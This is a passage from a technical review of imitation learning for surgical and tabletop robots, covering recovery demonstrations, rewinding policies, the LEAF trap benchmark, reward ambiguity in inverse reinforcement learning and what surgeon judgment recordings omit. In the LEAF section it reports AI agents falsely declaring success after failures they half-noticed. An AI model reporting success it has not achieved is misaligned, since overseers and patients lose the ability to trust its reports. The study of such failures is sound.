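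### A test with and without recovery data

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on a different task in *SimRetract*. In open surgery, a surgeon often positions a retractor, a hooked tool that holds tissue aside, and an assistant then takes over the handle. The team trained π0 to act as the assistant. The robot has to grasp the exposed part of the shaft while the surgeon is still holding the retractor, and it should keep the tissue in place when the surgeon lets go.

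A scripted program generated all the demonstrations in simulation. To demonstrate a recovery, the program interrupted a good approach at a random point, moved the arm slightly off course and planned a new path to the same grasp. Only the new path went into the training data. The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot with an artificial abdomen, using 50 retractor positions that two surgeons had chosen.

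| Training data | Grasp positions covered | Retractor grasped | Tissue still held aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary, 1,000 recoveries | 500 | 45 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| 500 ordinary | 500 | 39 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| 250 ordinary, 500 recoveries | 250 | 29 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Recovery data raised the rate of held retraction from 34% to 78%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In 17 positions, both policies grasped the retractor but only the one trained with recovery data kept the tissue in place, while the reverse happened in one position.

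The policies with and without recoveries trained for the same number of updates and on the same number of samples, so extra computing doesn't explain the result. But the policy with recoveries had 1,500 distinct episodes to learn from, while the one without had 500. The half-sized dataset had 750 episodes, two-thirds of them recoveries, and the policy trained on it did worse than the one trained on 500 ordinary episodes, which covered twice as many grasp positions. So adding episodes doesn't automatically help, and recoveries can't make up for a lack of variety in the task itself. The comparison lacks a policy trained on 1,500 ordinary episodes, which might have done very well if those episodes covered 1,500 grasp positions.

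This experiment tested a mild form of recovery, in which the robot had learned to get back on course during the approach. Each trial ended when the gripper first closed, so the robot never had to repair a failed grasp. In simulation, the recovery data hardly changed the typical grasp but prevented some very bad ones. The median movement of the retractor's tip after the handover was 6.7 mm with recovery data and 7.1 mm without, while the mean was 8.0 mm with it and 15.6 mm without.

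The theory of compounding error predicts this, and the recoveries play the same role as the noise that Zhang and colleagues added to their experts' commands. The recoveries also took little effort to produce, since a program generated all 1,000 and no surgeon had to stage any. But the simulator used the retractor's position as a stand-in for the tissue and didn't model how tissue deforms. The same approach would be much harder for a task like clipping, where success depends partly on how the tissue responds.

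### Returning to a known state

A robot could also recover without learning any new movements, by going back to a point where things were still fine. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that predict action chunks, without recovery demonstrations or recordings of failures.

The system first has to notice trouble. At each step, it compares the policy's new plan with the plan from one step earlier and averages the squared differences over the moments that both cover:

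discrepancy = average of (earlier plan − new plan)²

When the scene develops as it did in the demonstrations, the two plans nearly agree. A sharp rise in disagreement means that the policy's plan has changed suddenly, often because the robot has reached a state that the demonstrations didn't cover. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, at a level that about one frame in a thousand exceeds. Long runs will therefore produce some false alarms, which mostly just cause delays.

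To give the robot somewhere to return to, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marks safe moments in the demonstration videos before work starts, such as just after a grasp has closed. While the robot works, the system tracks which of these checkpoints the robot passed most recently. When the alarm goes off, the arm moves directly to the joint positions it had at that checkpoint, discards its old plan and tries again. If someone undoes a stage of the task, an earlier checkpoint becomes the best match and the robot can resume from there.

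Zheng and colleagues tested the system on six real two-armed tasks and three simulated tasks. They report large improvements, both when the policy failed by itself and when people interfered. In a fridge-closing task that can be done in more than one way, the robot succeeded 70% of the time when each checkpoint came from the most typical demonstration, and 62% when each was an average of all the demonstrations. As in the pulling example, averaging two good ways of doing a task may not produce a good one.

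Rewinding moves the arm back but leaves the rest of the world as it is. That is enough to recover from a missed grasp, and often from a dropped object if the policy knows how to pick it up from where it fell, but it doesn't remove a clip from a duct. Moving the arm directly back also works only if nothing is in the way, which was true on the researchers' tables but often isn't inside an abdomen. For cluttered spaces, the researchers suggest retracing the arm's recent path or using a motion planner.

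The alarm can also miss a failure, because a policy that is consistently wrong produces plans that agree with each other, which keeps the discrepancy low. In a trap, the robot would return to the checkpoint and do the same thing again.

### Traps

Xie and colleagues built LEAF to study failures that repetition can't fix. It has 40 simulated tasks, each with at least one hidden trap. In one, a thin card lies flat on a board, and a gripper coming down from above can't pinch it. The robot has to slide the card to the edge and grasp the part that sticks out. To check that each task was fair, the team ran a script written with knowledge of the trap, which had to succeed, and a script that took the common-sense approach, which had to fail.

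Most of the systems the team tested were agents, meaning general AI models that look at camera images, reason in words and use software tools to send the gripper to a chosen position. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of 120 trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. The team also fine-tuned four robot policies on successful runs only, and these succeeded on the first attempt in 6.5% to 16.1% of 31 trials.

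The two sets of trials differ because the policies were not tested on the easiest group of tasks, in which the gripper is slightly misaligned, or on the long tasks that chain several traps. The table includes only the four groups common to both sets. Among the fine-tuned policies, DM0.5-MEM had the highest score and π0.5 had one of the two lowest.

| Type of trap | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | π0.5 | DM0.5-MEM |
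|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot must restore something disturbed | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The usual strategy can't work | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A shape is misleading | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| A physical property is hidden | 12 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| All four | 51% | 47% | 6% | 16% |

The agents' advantage is clearest when something needs restoring. With misleading shapes, by contrast, the best agents and the best policy all succeeded in one-fifth of trials, although the policy's rate comes from a single success. Being an agent also doesn't guarantee good results, since GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each succeeded in only 7.5% of the full 120 trials.

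In one way, the comparison favors the fine-tuned policies. Each task came in three versions, and the policies were trained on successful runs from two of them and tested on the third. Their training data therefore included solutions to the same kind of trap, while the agents had to work out a solution themselves.

In other ways the comparison favors the agents. An agent names a position and the software moves the gripper there, whereas a policy has to produce every small movement. The policies also trained on little data, only some of the 1,043 successful runs in the LEAF release. Those runs came from software agents rather than skilled people, and where the agents rarely succeeded, there were few runs to copy. A large set of human demonstrations might give a much better result.

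GPT-6 Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of its successful first attempts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 68%. So the fine-tuned policies' training data probably included many repairs, but these didn't help the policies much. One likely reason is that a recording shows the gripper changing its approach but not the reasoning behind the change. A policy that learns to slide the card to the edge may not learn that this was a response to a failed pinch, especially if it has no memory of the pinch.

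The agents consistently did better when they kept the history of earlier tries than when they started each retry from scratch. With that history and up to three tries, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose to 86.7% and Opus 5.5's to 82.5%. π0.5 also improved, from 2 of 31 to 7 of 31, but repeated tries can raise a score through luck alone.

The best agents struggled mainly to work out what had gone wrong, and most of their errors disappeared when the researchers told them the hidden cause. Weaker agents also had trouble carrying out the solution. Written instructions to probe objects, check each step and revise the strategy gave the best results without any further training, of the setups the researchers compared.

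When an agent ends an attempt, LEAF requires it to state whether it completed the task. If the failure was hard to see, agents often noticed that something looked odd but explained it away and reported success. A false report of success from a surgical robot could be worse than a reported failure, because nobody would know to look for the leaking clip. The agents also rarely restored everything when a later action undid an earlier step.

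### Practice on the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, is the best-known example of learning from practice. Amin and colleagues found that, on some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Those gains came from human corrections as well as practice.

They also ran a test without any corrections, in which the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up. The shirt started in an arrangement that the earlier policy often folded wrongly. After two rounds of about 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It learned to avoid the mistake without a demonstrated repair, by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that didn't.

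This method needs some successes to learn from. A policy that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts should succeed about six times in 600, but one that never solves it learns only that everything it tried was bad. Practice should therefore work well on slips and on traps that the policy sometimes escapes by chance. A trap like the thin card may need a demonstration, or a model that can reason about why the card won't lift.

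Attempting to fold a shirt twelve hundred times takes some robot time and a person to reset the shirt. Clipping a duct that many times would use up a lot of ducts, unless the team used clips that don't lock, as the Johns Hopkins operators did. The robot could then practice placing the clip, but it would get no evidence about whether a clip held.

### The cost of each kind of recovery

A robot can recover without demonstrations of recovery when a mistake returns it to the start of a task it has already learned, as with the dropped needle. The team only has to vary the starting positions in its ordinary demonstrations, which it should do anyway.

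Teaching a robot to bring a misplaced tool back on target takes more data, but a manageable amount. SRT-H used about 570 staged recoveries per task, and SimRetract used 1,000 from a simulator. Fewer may be enough, because a clip applier that is 5 mm too far to the right needs much the same correction at either tube. To settle this, a team could use the gallbladder dataset to train one policy with recoveries for the left tube only and see whether it recovers as well on the right. If it does, half of the staged clipping and cutting mistakes were unnecessary.

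These results support the coverage view's claim that staged mistakes are enough, at least for slips that people can predict. They don't show that staged mistakes work as well as corrections during the robot's own attempts. SRT-H used both, *FlowScope* used corrections, and none of these teams compared equal numbers of the two. The feedback view is still stronger on mistakes that nobody thinks to stage, because a robot left to work will make them.

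The purpose view predicted that a robot that has the goal and can plan could recover without a demonstration. On first attempts at LEAF's tasks, GPT-6 Astra made an error, repaired it and succeeded in about 43% of trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in about 32%. These results are good evidence that such recovery is possible, but weaker evidence for surgery, because the agents worked on simulated tabletop tasks and their main weakness was diagnosis.

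If a duct is too thick for the clip to close, SRT-H could move the applier a little and squeeze again, but each new squeeze would fail for the same reason. A surgeon would try a larger clip or tie the duct with a suture. The 5,155 recoveries show operators bringing a tool back to the tube to finish the planned task, so the robot has no example of choosing a different task.

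## Whether the goal carries over when the motion must change

When a duct is too thick to clip, a surgeon can close it with a suture instead. A robot that has learned how to place a clip can make the same switch only if it has also learned that the clip is meant to close the duct, and if it can tie a suture.

### Many goals fit one behavior

Researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a goal from recorded behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores each step, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the expert's behavior and searches for a reward that would make this behavior optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three methods for finding such a reward and identified the main obstacle, which is that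 many rewards fit the same behavior.

A reward of zero for every action fits any demonstration, because every action is then equally good and whatever the surgeon did was optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out this reward, since a person with no preferences might happen to act exactly like a person who wants the duct closed.

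Other rewards fit for a less trivial reason. Let Φ(s) be any score for situation s, such as how close the clip applier is to the duct. Suppose the original reward pays only for a closed clip, and someone adds this bonus for each move from situation s to situation s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Roughly speaking, the bonus pays the robot for approaching the duct and charges it for moving away. Over an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the bonuses add up to

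[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every later Φ is added once and subtracted once, so only the Φ of the starting situation is left. No action can change where the robot started, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this holds in every environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is also safe, but any other change can alter the best policy in some environment. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the safe changes rescale and shift an attempt's total score, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit rescales and shifts a temperature.

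This ambiguity does no harm, since a robot would act the same way under either reward. A more serious ambiguity is whether the reward is for an action or for its result. Suppose that 99% of clips squeezed in the right place stay shut in the laboratory. A reward of 1 for a clip that stays shut and a reward of 0.99 for a squeeze in the right place then predict the same behavior. On a duct too thick for any clip to stay shut, a robot rewarded for shut clips would gain nothing by squeezing, but a robot rewarded for squeezes would keep squeezing.

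Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom is left. They assume that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and picks them less often the worse they are. If π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, then every reward of this form fits:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) after action a)

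The number λ measures how random the expert's choices are. The function v gives the overall value of being in a situation, and it can be anything, because for each choice of v exactly one reward fits the behavior. With 100 situations and 5 possible actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The expert's choices supply only 400 independent numbers, since the five probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free. The average in the formula also depends on how the surroundings respond to an action. A reward fitted in the laboratory therefore depends on the responses there, such as the 0.99 for a squeeze.

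A flawless expert would reveal even less, because perfect actions show which option was best but not how much better it was than the others. Hansen and colleagues kept only complete and correct recordings of the gallbladder tasks. That probably helped behavior cloning, but it may have removed some evidence of what the operators cared about.

### What narrows the choice

Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the expert's behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero, under which all behavior scores the same, but the expert's real goal may not be the one with the widest margin. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes another common approach, maximum entropy, which keeps assumptions to a minimum by selecting the most random policy that still fits the demonstrations. This determines which policy to attribute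 to the expert, but many rewards can still explain that policy.

Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic model and the maximum-entropy model are equivalent. Economists attribute variation in choices to private shocks and roboticists attribute it to deliberate randomness, but these explanations can't be distinguished from recordings. One solution from economics is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every situation, which would supply the 100 missing numbers. A natural choice is doing nothing, with a reward of zero. In surgery, this assumption would fail once an artery started to bleed, because doing nothing would then harm the patient.

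Demonstrations in varied environments can provide evidence about an expert's goal that would otherwise have to be assumed. Cao and colleagues prove that if an expert pursues the same goal in two sufficiently different environments, the behavior determines the reward up to an added constant. However, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward stays ambiguous if suitable bonuses, one for each environment, turn it into the same new reward in both. A second laboratory where 99% of clips stay shut would therefore add no evidence. A few ducts too thick for the clips would show whether the operator wanted the duct closed, because an operator with that goal would stop squeezing.

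All of this assumes that the expert was pursuing the goal. The gallbladder operators mostly used clips with disabled latches, so they squeezed, let go and moved on. An observer who judged only by their behavior would conclude that it doesn't matter whether a clip locks.

### The tube on the left

A robot trained on the gallbladder recordings might aim for the cystic duct or for whichever tube is on the left. Only a test on an organ with the tubes reversed would show which. No such test is known, so the following is a thought experiment.

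Suppose an operator with either aim follows it 95% of the time. One recording of an operator starting on the right when the organ is reversed multiplies the odds in favor of "duct" by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and two multiply them by 361. A method that compares explicit goals would need only a couple of reversed organs to choose correctly.

Behavior cloning would learn much less from reversed recordings. One reversed recording among a thousand contributes about 0.1% of the training sum, and a large network could fit it as a special case without changing what it does on the next reversed organ.

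SRT-H's instructions complicate the test because they name the left and right tubes. The lower policy is correct to go left when the instruction says left, so the test depends on which tube the upper policy names first. The upper policy would start on the left, with the artery, if it goes by position, and on the right, with the duct, if it recognizes the duct by its appearance. Researchers could get a rough answer without a rare organ by running the upper policy on mirrored images, but mirroring would also swap the instruments, and that alone might cause errors.

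If the robot mixed up the two tubes, only the order would change, because it clips and cuts both. The mistake would matter more if the surgeon wanted a larger clip on the duct, or wanted only one of the tubes clipped.

### The Imitator Game

Zhou and colleagues built the Imitator Game around replacing objects such as a teapot, which is easier than finding a reversed organ. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the same task in its own scene, which differs from the one in the video by one of four degrees.

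In one task, a person demonstrates making tea by steeping a tea bag. At the easiest level, the robot has the same objects in the same places, so repeating the movement would work. At the next level, the tea bag is somewhere else, and the robot needs a new path to the same result. At the third level, a similar object, loose tea leaves, replaces the tea bag, and the robot has to handle it differently to make the same drink. At the hardest level, the robot has only matcha powder, so it has to mix a drink instead of steeping one. The robot isn't told which level it is on.

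The dataset contains more than 20,000 pairs of human videos and robot recordings, about half of them from simulation, covering more than 50 tasks in homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. The researchers trained nine models in 15 variants. Four, including π0.5, were vision-language-action models and received a detailed written description of the video. The others, including ACT and a diffusion policy, received information from the video itself. The researchers trained only the part of each model that produces actions.

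In simulation, a program checked whether each attempt reached the goal. For pouring, the robot had to get enough liquid into the cup without spilling too much. Ten volunteers also watched the video of the person beside two anonymous robot attempts. They judged whether each attempt succeeded, scored how well it imitated the person, and chose the better one. They made 15,000 comparisons for simulation and 5,000 for the real robots. On the same simulated attempts, the success rates based on the volunteers' judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the program's.

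The table shows average success rates for all the models in simulation and for four of them on real robots. The main training data did not include the new tasks, but each model got ten robot demonstrations per new task before the test.

| Robot's scene | Trained tasks, real | New tasks, real | Trained tasks, simulated | New tasks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the video | 54% | 42% | 62% | 58% |
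| Rearranged | 55% | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Similar object | 54% | 39% | 48% | 37% |
| Different kind of object | 39% | 29% | 63% | 54% |

On the real robots, the success rate held up through the similar-object level and then fell by a little over a quarter, though Zhou and colleagues call this a collapse. On the new tasks, about two-thirds of the drop came from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29% while ACT stayed at 33%. Each set also had only five tasks, with one replacement object per task, so a few awkward objects could account for much of the difference.

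The results were quite different in simulation, where the similar-object level was the hardest, partly because the researchers had also changed which arm the robot had to use. The simulated robot could often handle a different kind of object with roughly the movements it already knew. A real replacement object has its own weight and shape and may need a different grip, so the comparison between levels relies on the results from real robots.

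Before the ten demonstrations, no model succeeded on new tasks more than 13% of the time in simulation, and the best rate on a real robot was XSkill's 29%. Ten demonstrations per task raised simulated success from 10% to 73% for XSkill and from 3% to 67% for GR00T-N1.6, a vision-language-action model. Without the earlier training on paired videos, the two models reached only 35% and 21% after the same demonstrations. The paired training mattered much less for ACT and π0.5, which reached 76% and 80% without it.

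To check whether the policies used the video at all, the researchers also showed them a video of an unrelated task. The diffusion policy's success at the original task fell from 67% to zero. ACT's fell from 81% to 30%, so it apparently worked out the task from the scene alone in almost a third of attempts.

### A missing goal or a missing skill

A robot that fails with a different kind of object may have missed the purpose of the task, or it may be unable to handle the object. The failures on the real robots suggest both happen. When the task was to put a remote control in a box and the box had been replaced, some policies picked up the remote convincingly but put it in the wrong place. Others failed to lift it high enough or let go too early. Across the tasks, many failures came from poor timing at contact, such as when a thin spoon slipped or the gripper closed before it reached the object.

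The effect of the ten demonstrations also suggests that the main obstacle was skill. Before them, the real robots trained on the most data succeeded 25% of the time with a different kind of object and 23% in the same scene as the video. Afterward, success rose to 36% with a different object and 48% in the same scene. If the main obstacle had been understanding the purpose, the robots should have done worse with a different object from the start, though success was so low that a difference would have been hard to see.

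Success wouldn't prove that a policy had inferred the purpose either, because the training data covered all four levels equally. A policy could have learned to match a video of a tea bag to the movements for mixing matcha without learning that both make a drink.

A simple control would be to leave the robot's scene as it is and show the robot a video of a person using the matcha powder. If the robot then did as well as it does at the easiest level, it had been missing the goal, but if it still failed, it had been missing the skill.

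### Inferring the goal and planning the motion

Zandonati and colleagues designed their system, Rational Inverse Reasoning, to infer the goal and leave the movements to a planner.

The goal is a short Python program that takes a list of the objects in a scene and returns the conditions to achieve, their order, and any constraints to respect along the way. In one task, the demonstrator puts utensils into a pot upright, in order of size. The right program finds whatever utensils are in the new scene, sorts them by size, and gives the planner the goal of placing each one upright in the pot. The system gets one to three demonstrations and no description of the task in words. A model trained on images and text proposes programs that might explain the demonstrations.

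The planner then tests each program against the demonstrations and rejects any program whose conditions a demonstration broke. For each remaining program, it works out other ways the person could have met the same conditions, because an unnecessary detour suggests that the person wanted something along the way. It also estimates how much each condition narrows the options. Suppose a person sets a mug on a coaster, keeping it upright the whole way. If only 2% of the easy ways to get the mug there happen to keep it upright, the demonstration is 50 times (1/0.02) as probable when staying upright was part of the goal. The image-and-text model uses the scores to revise its programs, and the process repeats.

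In a 2D simulation with 25 mostly spatial tasks, the system acted correctly in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scoring, the same model was correct 19% of the time after one demonstration and 22% after three. On ten harder tasks that involved conditions or counting, it was correct 24% of the time after three demonstrations with the scoring and 14% without it.

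The researchers tested the system on four long sorting and tidying tasks with a real robot arm. It inferred the correct goal for three of them from a single demonstration. In new scenes, its plans were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scoring, the rate after three demonstrations dropped to 10%.

A plan counted as right if it worked in a computer reconstruction of the scene, so these figures don't measure physical success. The real arm also missed and dropped objects, and it couldn't correct these errors because it carried out its long plans open loop.

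The method needs a planner with the necessary skills and cameras that yield an accurate 3D model of every relevant object. The person must also act sensibly by a measure of cost that the researchers chose. If a surgeon steers around fragile tissue and the cameras don't show that it is fragile, the system could mistake the detour for part of the goal.

### Completing a failed attempt

Both of these projects cite a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. Infants aged 18 months watched an adult try and fail to do something with a toy, such as pull apart a small dumbbell. When given the toy, they usually pulled it apart, about as often as infants who had seen an adult succeed. Infants who watched a mechanical device make the same failed movements were much less likely to do so.

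A policy cloned from the adult's attempts would learn to let its grip slip. The infants instead completed an action nobody had shown them, which is good evidence that they inferred a goal. But they already knew how to pull, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing the goal can make up for lacking a skill.

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a case where a robot that copies a person would go wrong even with perfect information about the person's behavior. The person stacks blocks in about three seconds, which works 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Under many natural definitions of copying, the best copy is a robot that fails every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks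 slowly.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the mismatch between two behaviors, gives the same result. For a robot that always does one thing, it is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the person does that thing:

Always fail: log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0

Always stack slowly: log(1/0), which is infinite

Burnwal and colleagues describe adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods that minimize a divergence of this kind by training the robot until a classifier can't tell its behavior from the expert's. The argument applies most directly to those methods. Behavior cloning compares single actions and never scores a whole attempt, so a robot trained that way wouldn't settle on failing. If it were slow, it would try to match each of the person's movements and fall behind. But it would still have no reason to prefer a slow success, which is what the person wants.

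Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximize something, such as a reward inferred from the person's behavior or a human rater's score. He considers this sensible but would like to avoid the problems of maximization. Reward ambiguity makes this concern more pressing because a robot that had inferred "squeeze in the right place" would pursue that goal just as hard as it would the real one.

### Goals from words and pretraining

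Telling a robot the goal is simpler than having it infer the goal from motions. A model pretrained on images and text may also have learned what people use teapots and clips for. On this argument, vision-language-action models have the goal before they are trained on any demonstrations.

In the simulated Imitator Game, π0.5, which was instructed in words, learned the new tasks from ten demonstrations better than any other model. Its success on trained tasks fell from 73% to 15% when it was given the description of a similar but different task, which shows that it used the instructions. Rational Inverse Reasoning depends on a pretrained model to suggest plausible goals. In the LEAF tests, the best agents mostly succeeded even when the usual strategy couldn't work, so a general model can change the method and keep the goal.

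But stating the goal didn't make π0.5 competent on a real robot. It received hand-checked descriptions of the task's purpose, the layout and the order of the steps. Before the ten demonstrations, it still succeeded at only about 4% of new tasks, however much paired data it had trained on, while the policies that used the video reached 25% to 33% with the most data. The arm jittered, and the grippers closed too early or not at all. A better description would not have fixed these failures of skill.

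Pretraining didn't reliably enable a model to infer an unstated goal either. In the real-robot tests by Zandonati and colleagues, the image-and-text model never found the correct goal without the planner's scoring, even when it had a full description of the scene. Newer models might do better.

A general model like those in LEAF could probably suggest tying off a duct that is too thick to clip. But a surgical robot would first have to detect that the clip hadn't closed, and to act on the suggestion, it would need to have learned to tie a suture around living tissue.

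## How much of a surgeon's judgment is in the data

Tying off a thick duct takes skill with a needle, but the surgeon first has to decide that a clip won't work. Gallbladder removal involves many such decisions. The most dangerous ones come before the first clip, so the Johns Hopkins recordings, which begin with that clip, don't include them.

### What the surgeon decides

The cystic duct joins the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. Inflammation and scarring can make the two hard to tell apart. A surgeon who mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct may clip and cut it, an injury that often requires major repair surgery. In 2003 Lawrence Way and colleagues analyzed 252 bile duct injuries from operations through small incisions. They attributed 97% mainly to surgeons misperceiving the anatomy and 3% to faulty technique.

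The standard protection is to clear the area until the surgeon has the "critical view of safety". A clinical trial entry on Syfrah lists three criteria for this view. The surgeon has to clear all fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the small area between the gallbladder, the liver and the main bile duct. Only two structures, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, should be visible entering the gallbladder. The lower third of the gallbladder has to be separated from the liver.

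The criteria resemble a checklist, but the surgeon still has to judge whether the tissue is clear enough and whether more cutting would do harm. If surgeons can't get the view, they can X-ray the ducts with dye, call a colleague, remove only part of the gallbladder, switch to open surgery or stop. SAGES (2025), the American society for surgeons who do these operations, argues in a white paper on robotic gallbladder removal that the principles of safe surgery must still come first, whatever the technology. Through its safety program, SAGES also advises surgeons to pause briefly before clipping or cutting.

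Expert surgeons do much of an operation automatically and switch to deliberate effort when the situation calls for it. Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto who has studied these switches with her colleagues since the 2000s, describes this judgment as "slowing down when you should." Surgeons plan some of the switches in advance, perhaps because a scan showed a difficult vessel, and make others in response to something unexpected. They may stop completely, ask for quiet, or just concentrate harder while continuing to operate. A complete stop would appear in a robot's log as rows without movement, but harder concentration might not appear at all.

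Surgeons asked to explain their decisions describe only some of them. In 2014 Maura Sullivan and colleagues recorded three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled through cognitive task analysis, a method of structured interviews that draws out knowledge people use without noticing. On average the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The list contained only five decisions, so the 73% figure is rough, but it suggests that adding a surgeon's commentary to each demonstration would still leave many decisions unexplained.

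### How the gallbladder recordings were made

Two research assistants, neither of them a clinician, made the published SRT-H recordings, although Tomorrow's World Today and Medical Brief both described the system as trained on videos of surgeons. One of the assistants produced about 94% of the demonstrations and worked on 31 of the 34 organs, so the data mostly show how one careful person places clips.

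Surgeons did influence the recordings indirectly, through the surgical resident who trained the assistants and through a 2021 SAGES consensus that supplied the terms for dividing the work into tasks. But Hansen and colleagues also made a series of practical choices, each of which took a decision away from the operator:

| Choice | Practical reason | Judgment it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dissect each organ before recording | Both tubes must be clearly visible for safe clipping | Identifying the structures and deciding whether the view is good enough |
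| Exclude about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy | The task sequence needs two separable tubes | Recognizing unusual anatomy and changing the plan |
| Hold the organ and the camera still | Reproduces the layout of a human operation | Choosing how to expose the tubes and where to look |
| Mark starting positions in the operator's headset | Makes the recordings start and end consistently | Deciding where to begin and how to approach |
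| Use clips that don't lock and leave the scissors partly open | Allows many repetitions on one organ | Committing to a step that can't be undone, and checking the result |
| Record each task separately, in a fixed order | Folder names can serve as labels | Deciding what to do next |
| Trim the recordings and keep only correct ones | Removes uninformative or flawed material | Hesitating, abandoning an attempt or calling for help |

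These choices made sense for a team that wanted thousands of examples of clipping and cutting. Each organ has only two tubes to cut, so without the scissors trick the collection could have included at most 68 cutting demonstrations.

In most cutting demonstrations, the operator positioned the scissors around the tube and left them partly open. The team later used software to add the closing of the jaws to the motion data at a steady rate, so in most cases the irreversible step was not recorded from a person. An operator who knows that the blades won't close has no reason to look once more and open the scissors again, as a surgeon about to cut a real duct might.

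Restoring the excluded organs would probably not help much. If the 34 organs were the 90% that passed, the team turned away only about four. Those would have included crossed tubes and branching arteries, with perhaps one or two examples of each. The operators would also have needed a surgeon to tell them what to do.

The recordings fit a cautious rule and a reckless one equally well. "Clip when both tubes are clearly visible" and "clip whenever the clip applier is loaded" predict the same action in every demonstration, because the tubes were always visible. SRT-H's upper policy chooses the next task, which is one decision the operators didn't make while recording, but it learned to choose from a fixed sequence of tasks.

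Hansen and colleagues describe the eight organs in SRT-H's test only as unseen tissue and give no selection criteria, so it is unclear whether the organs went through the same screening. Even without screening, if one organ in ten is abnormal, the chance of drawing eight normal ones is about 43% (0.9⁸). The perfect result is therefore weak evidence about how SRT-H handles unusual anatomy, whether or not the organs were screened.

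### Expertise that does appear in motion

Recordings of real surgeons contain much more. STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026), a newsletter item, summarizes an Annals of Surgery study by Ballo, Billato, Filicori and colleagues of 234 robotic gallbladder dissections. Motion data alone scored 0.97 out of 1 at distinguishing attending (fully qualified) surgeons from trainees. At predicting outcomes, motion data and clinical details about the case each scored 0.72, and the two together scored 0.75.

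The newsletter doesn't name the measure, but it is probably the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is common in studies like this. An AUROC of 0.97 would mean that the model ranks a randomly chosen attending and trainee correctly 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so 0.72 for outcomes is useful but far from reliable.

This is good evidence that experience affects how the instruments move. It comes from dissection, the part of the operation in which surgeons work out the anatomy, which the ImitateCholec team finished before recording. Some of the difference may come from judgment, since a surgeon who knows where the duct should be makes fewer false starts. A policy trained on those movements might also make somewhat fewer.

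But a model can recognize an experienced surgeon from smoother, faster movements alone, without learning anything about the surgeon's decisions. Attendings also tend to take over when an operation gets difficult, so they and the trainees may not have been doing quite the same work. *Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass* (Li, AbuHasan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that motion measures distinguished experienced surgeons from trainees in 31 stomach operations. Only two experienced surgeons took part, however, so the measures may partly reflect their own habits.

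Video models show a similar limit. *Automated Video-Based Analysis of Surgical Meta-competencies Using Computer Vision* tested a model that graded surgeons' skill in 2,862 short clips of gallbladder surgery. The model's AUROC for dissection quality was 91.5% when surgeons were exposing the gallbladder, a fairly simple step, but only 63.8% when they were working in the hepatocystic triangle, where a mistake can injure the bile duct. The model may have missed the signs of good judgment there, or human graders may find that step harder to score.

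### Writing the decisions down

Researchers can also try to capture an expert's decisions directly. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the assistant who holds the camera while a surgeon operates through small incisions. A good assistant follows what the surgeon is doing, guesses what the surgeon needs to see, and decides whether moving the camera is worth the disturbance. The framework has a separate part for each ability.

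A neural network first describes the scene. It identifies the stage of the operation, outlines the instruments and tissues, and labels each action with an instrument, a verb and a target, such as "scissors, cut, artery." The researchers trained it on images that experts had labeled.

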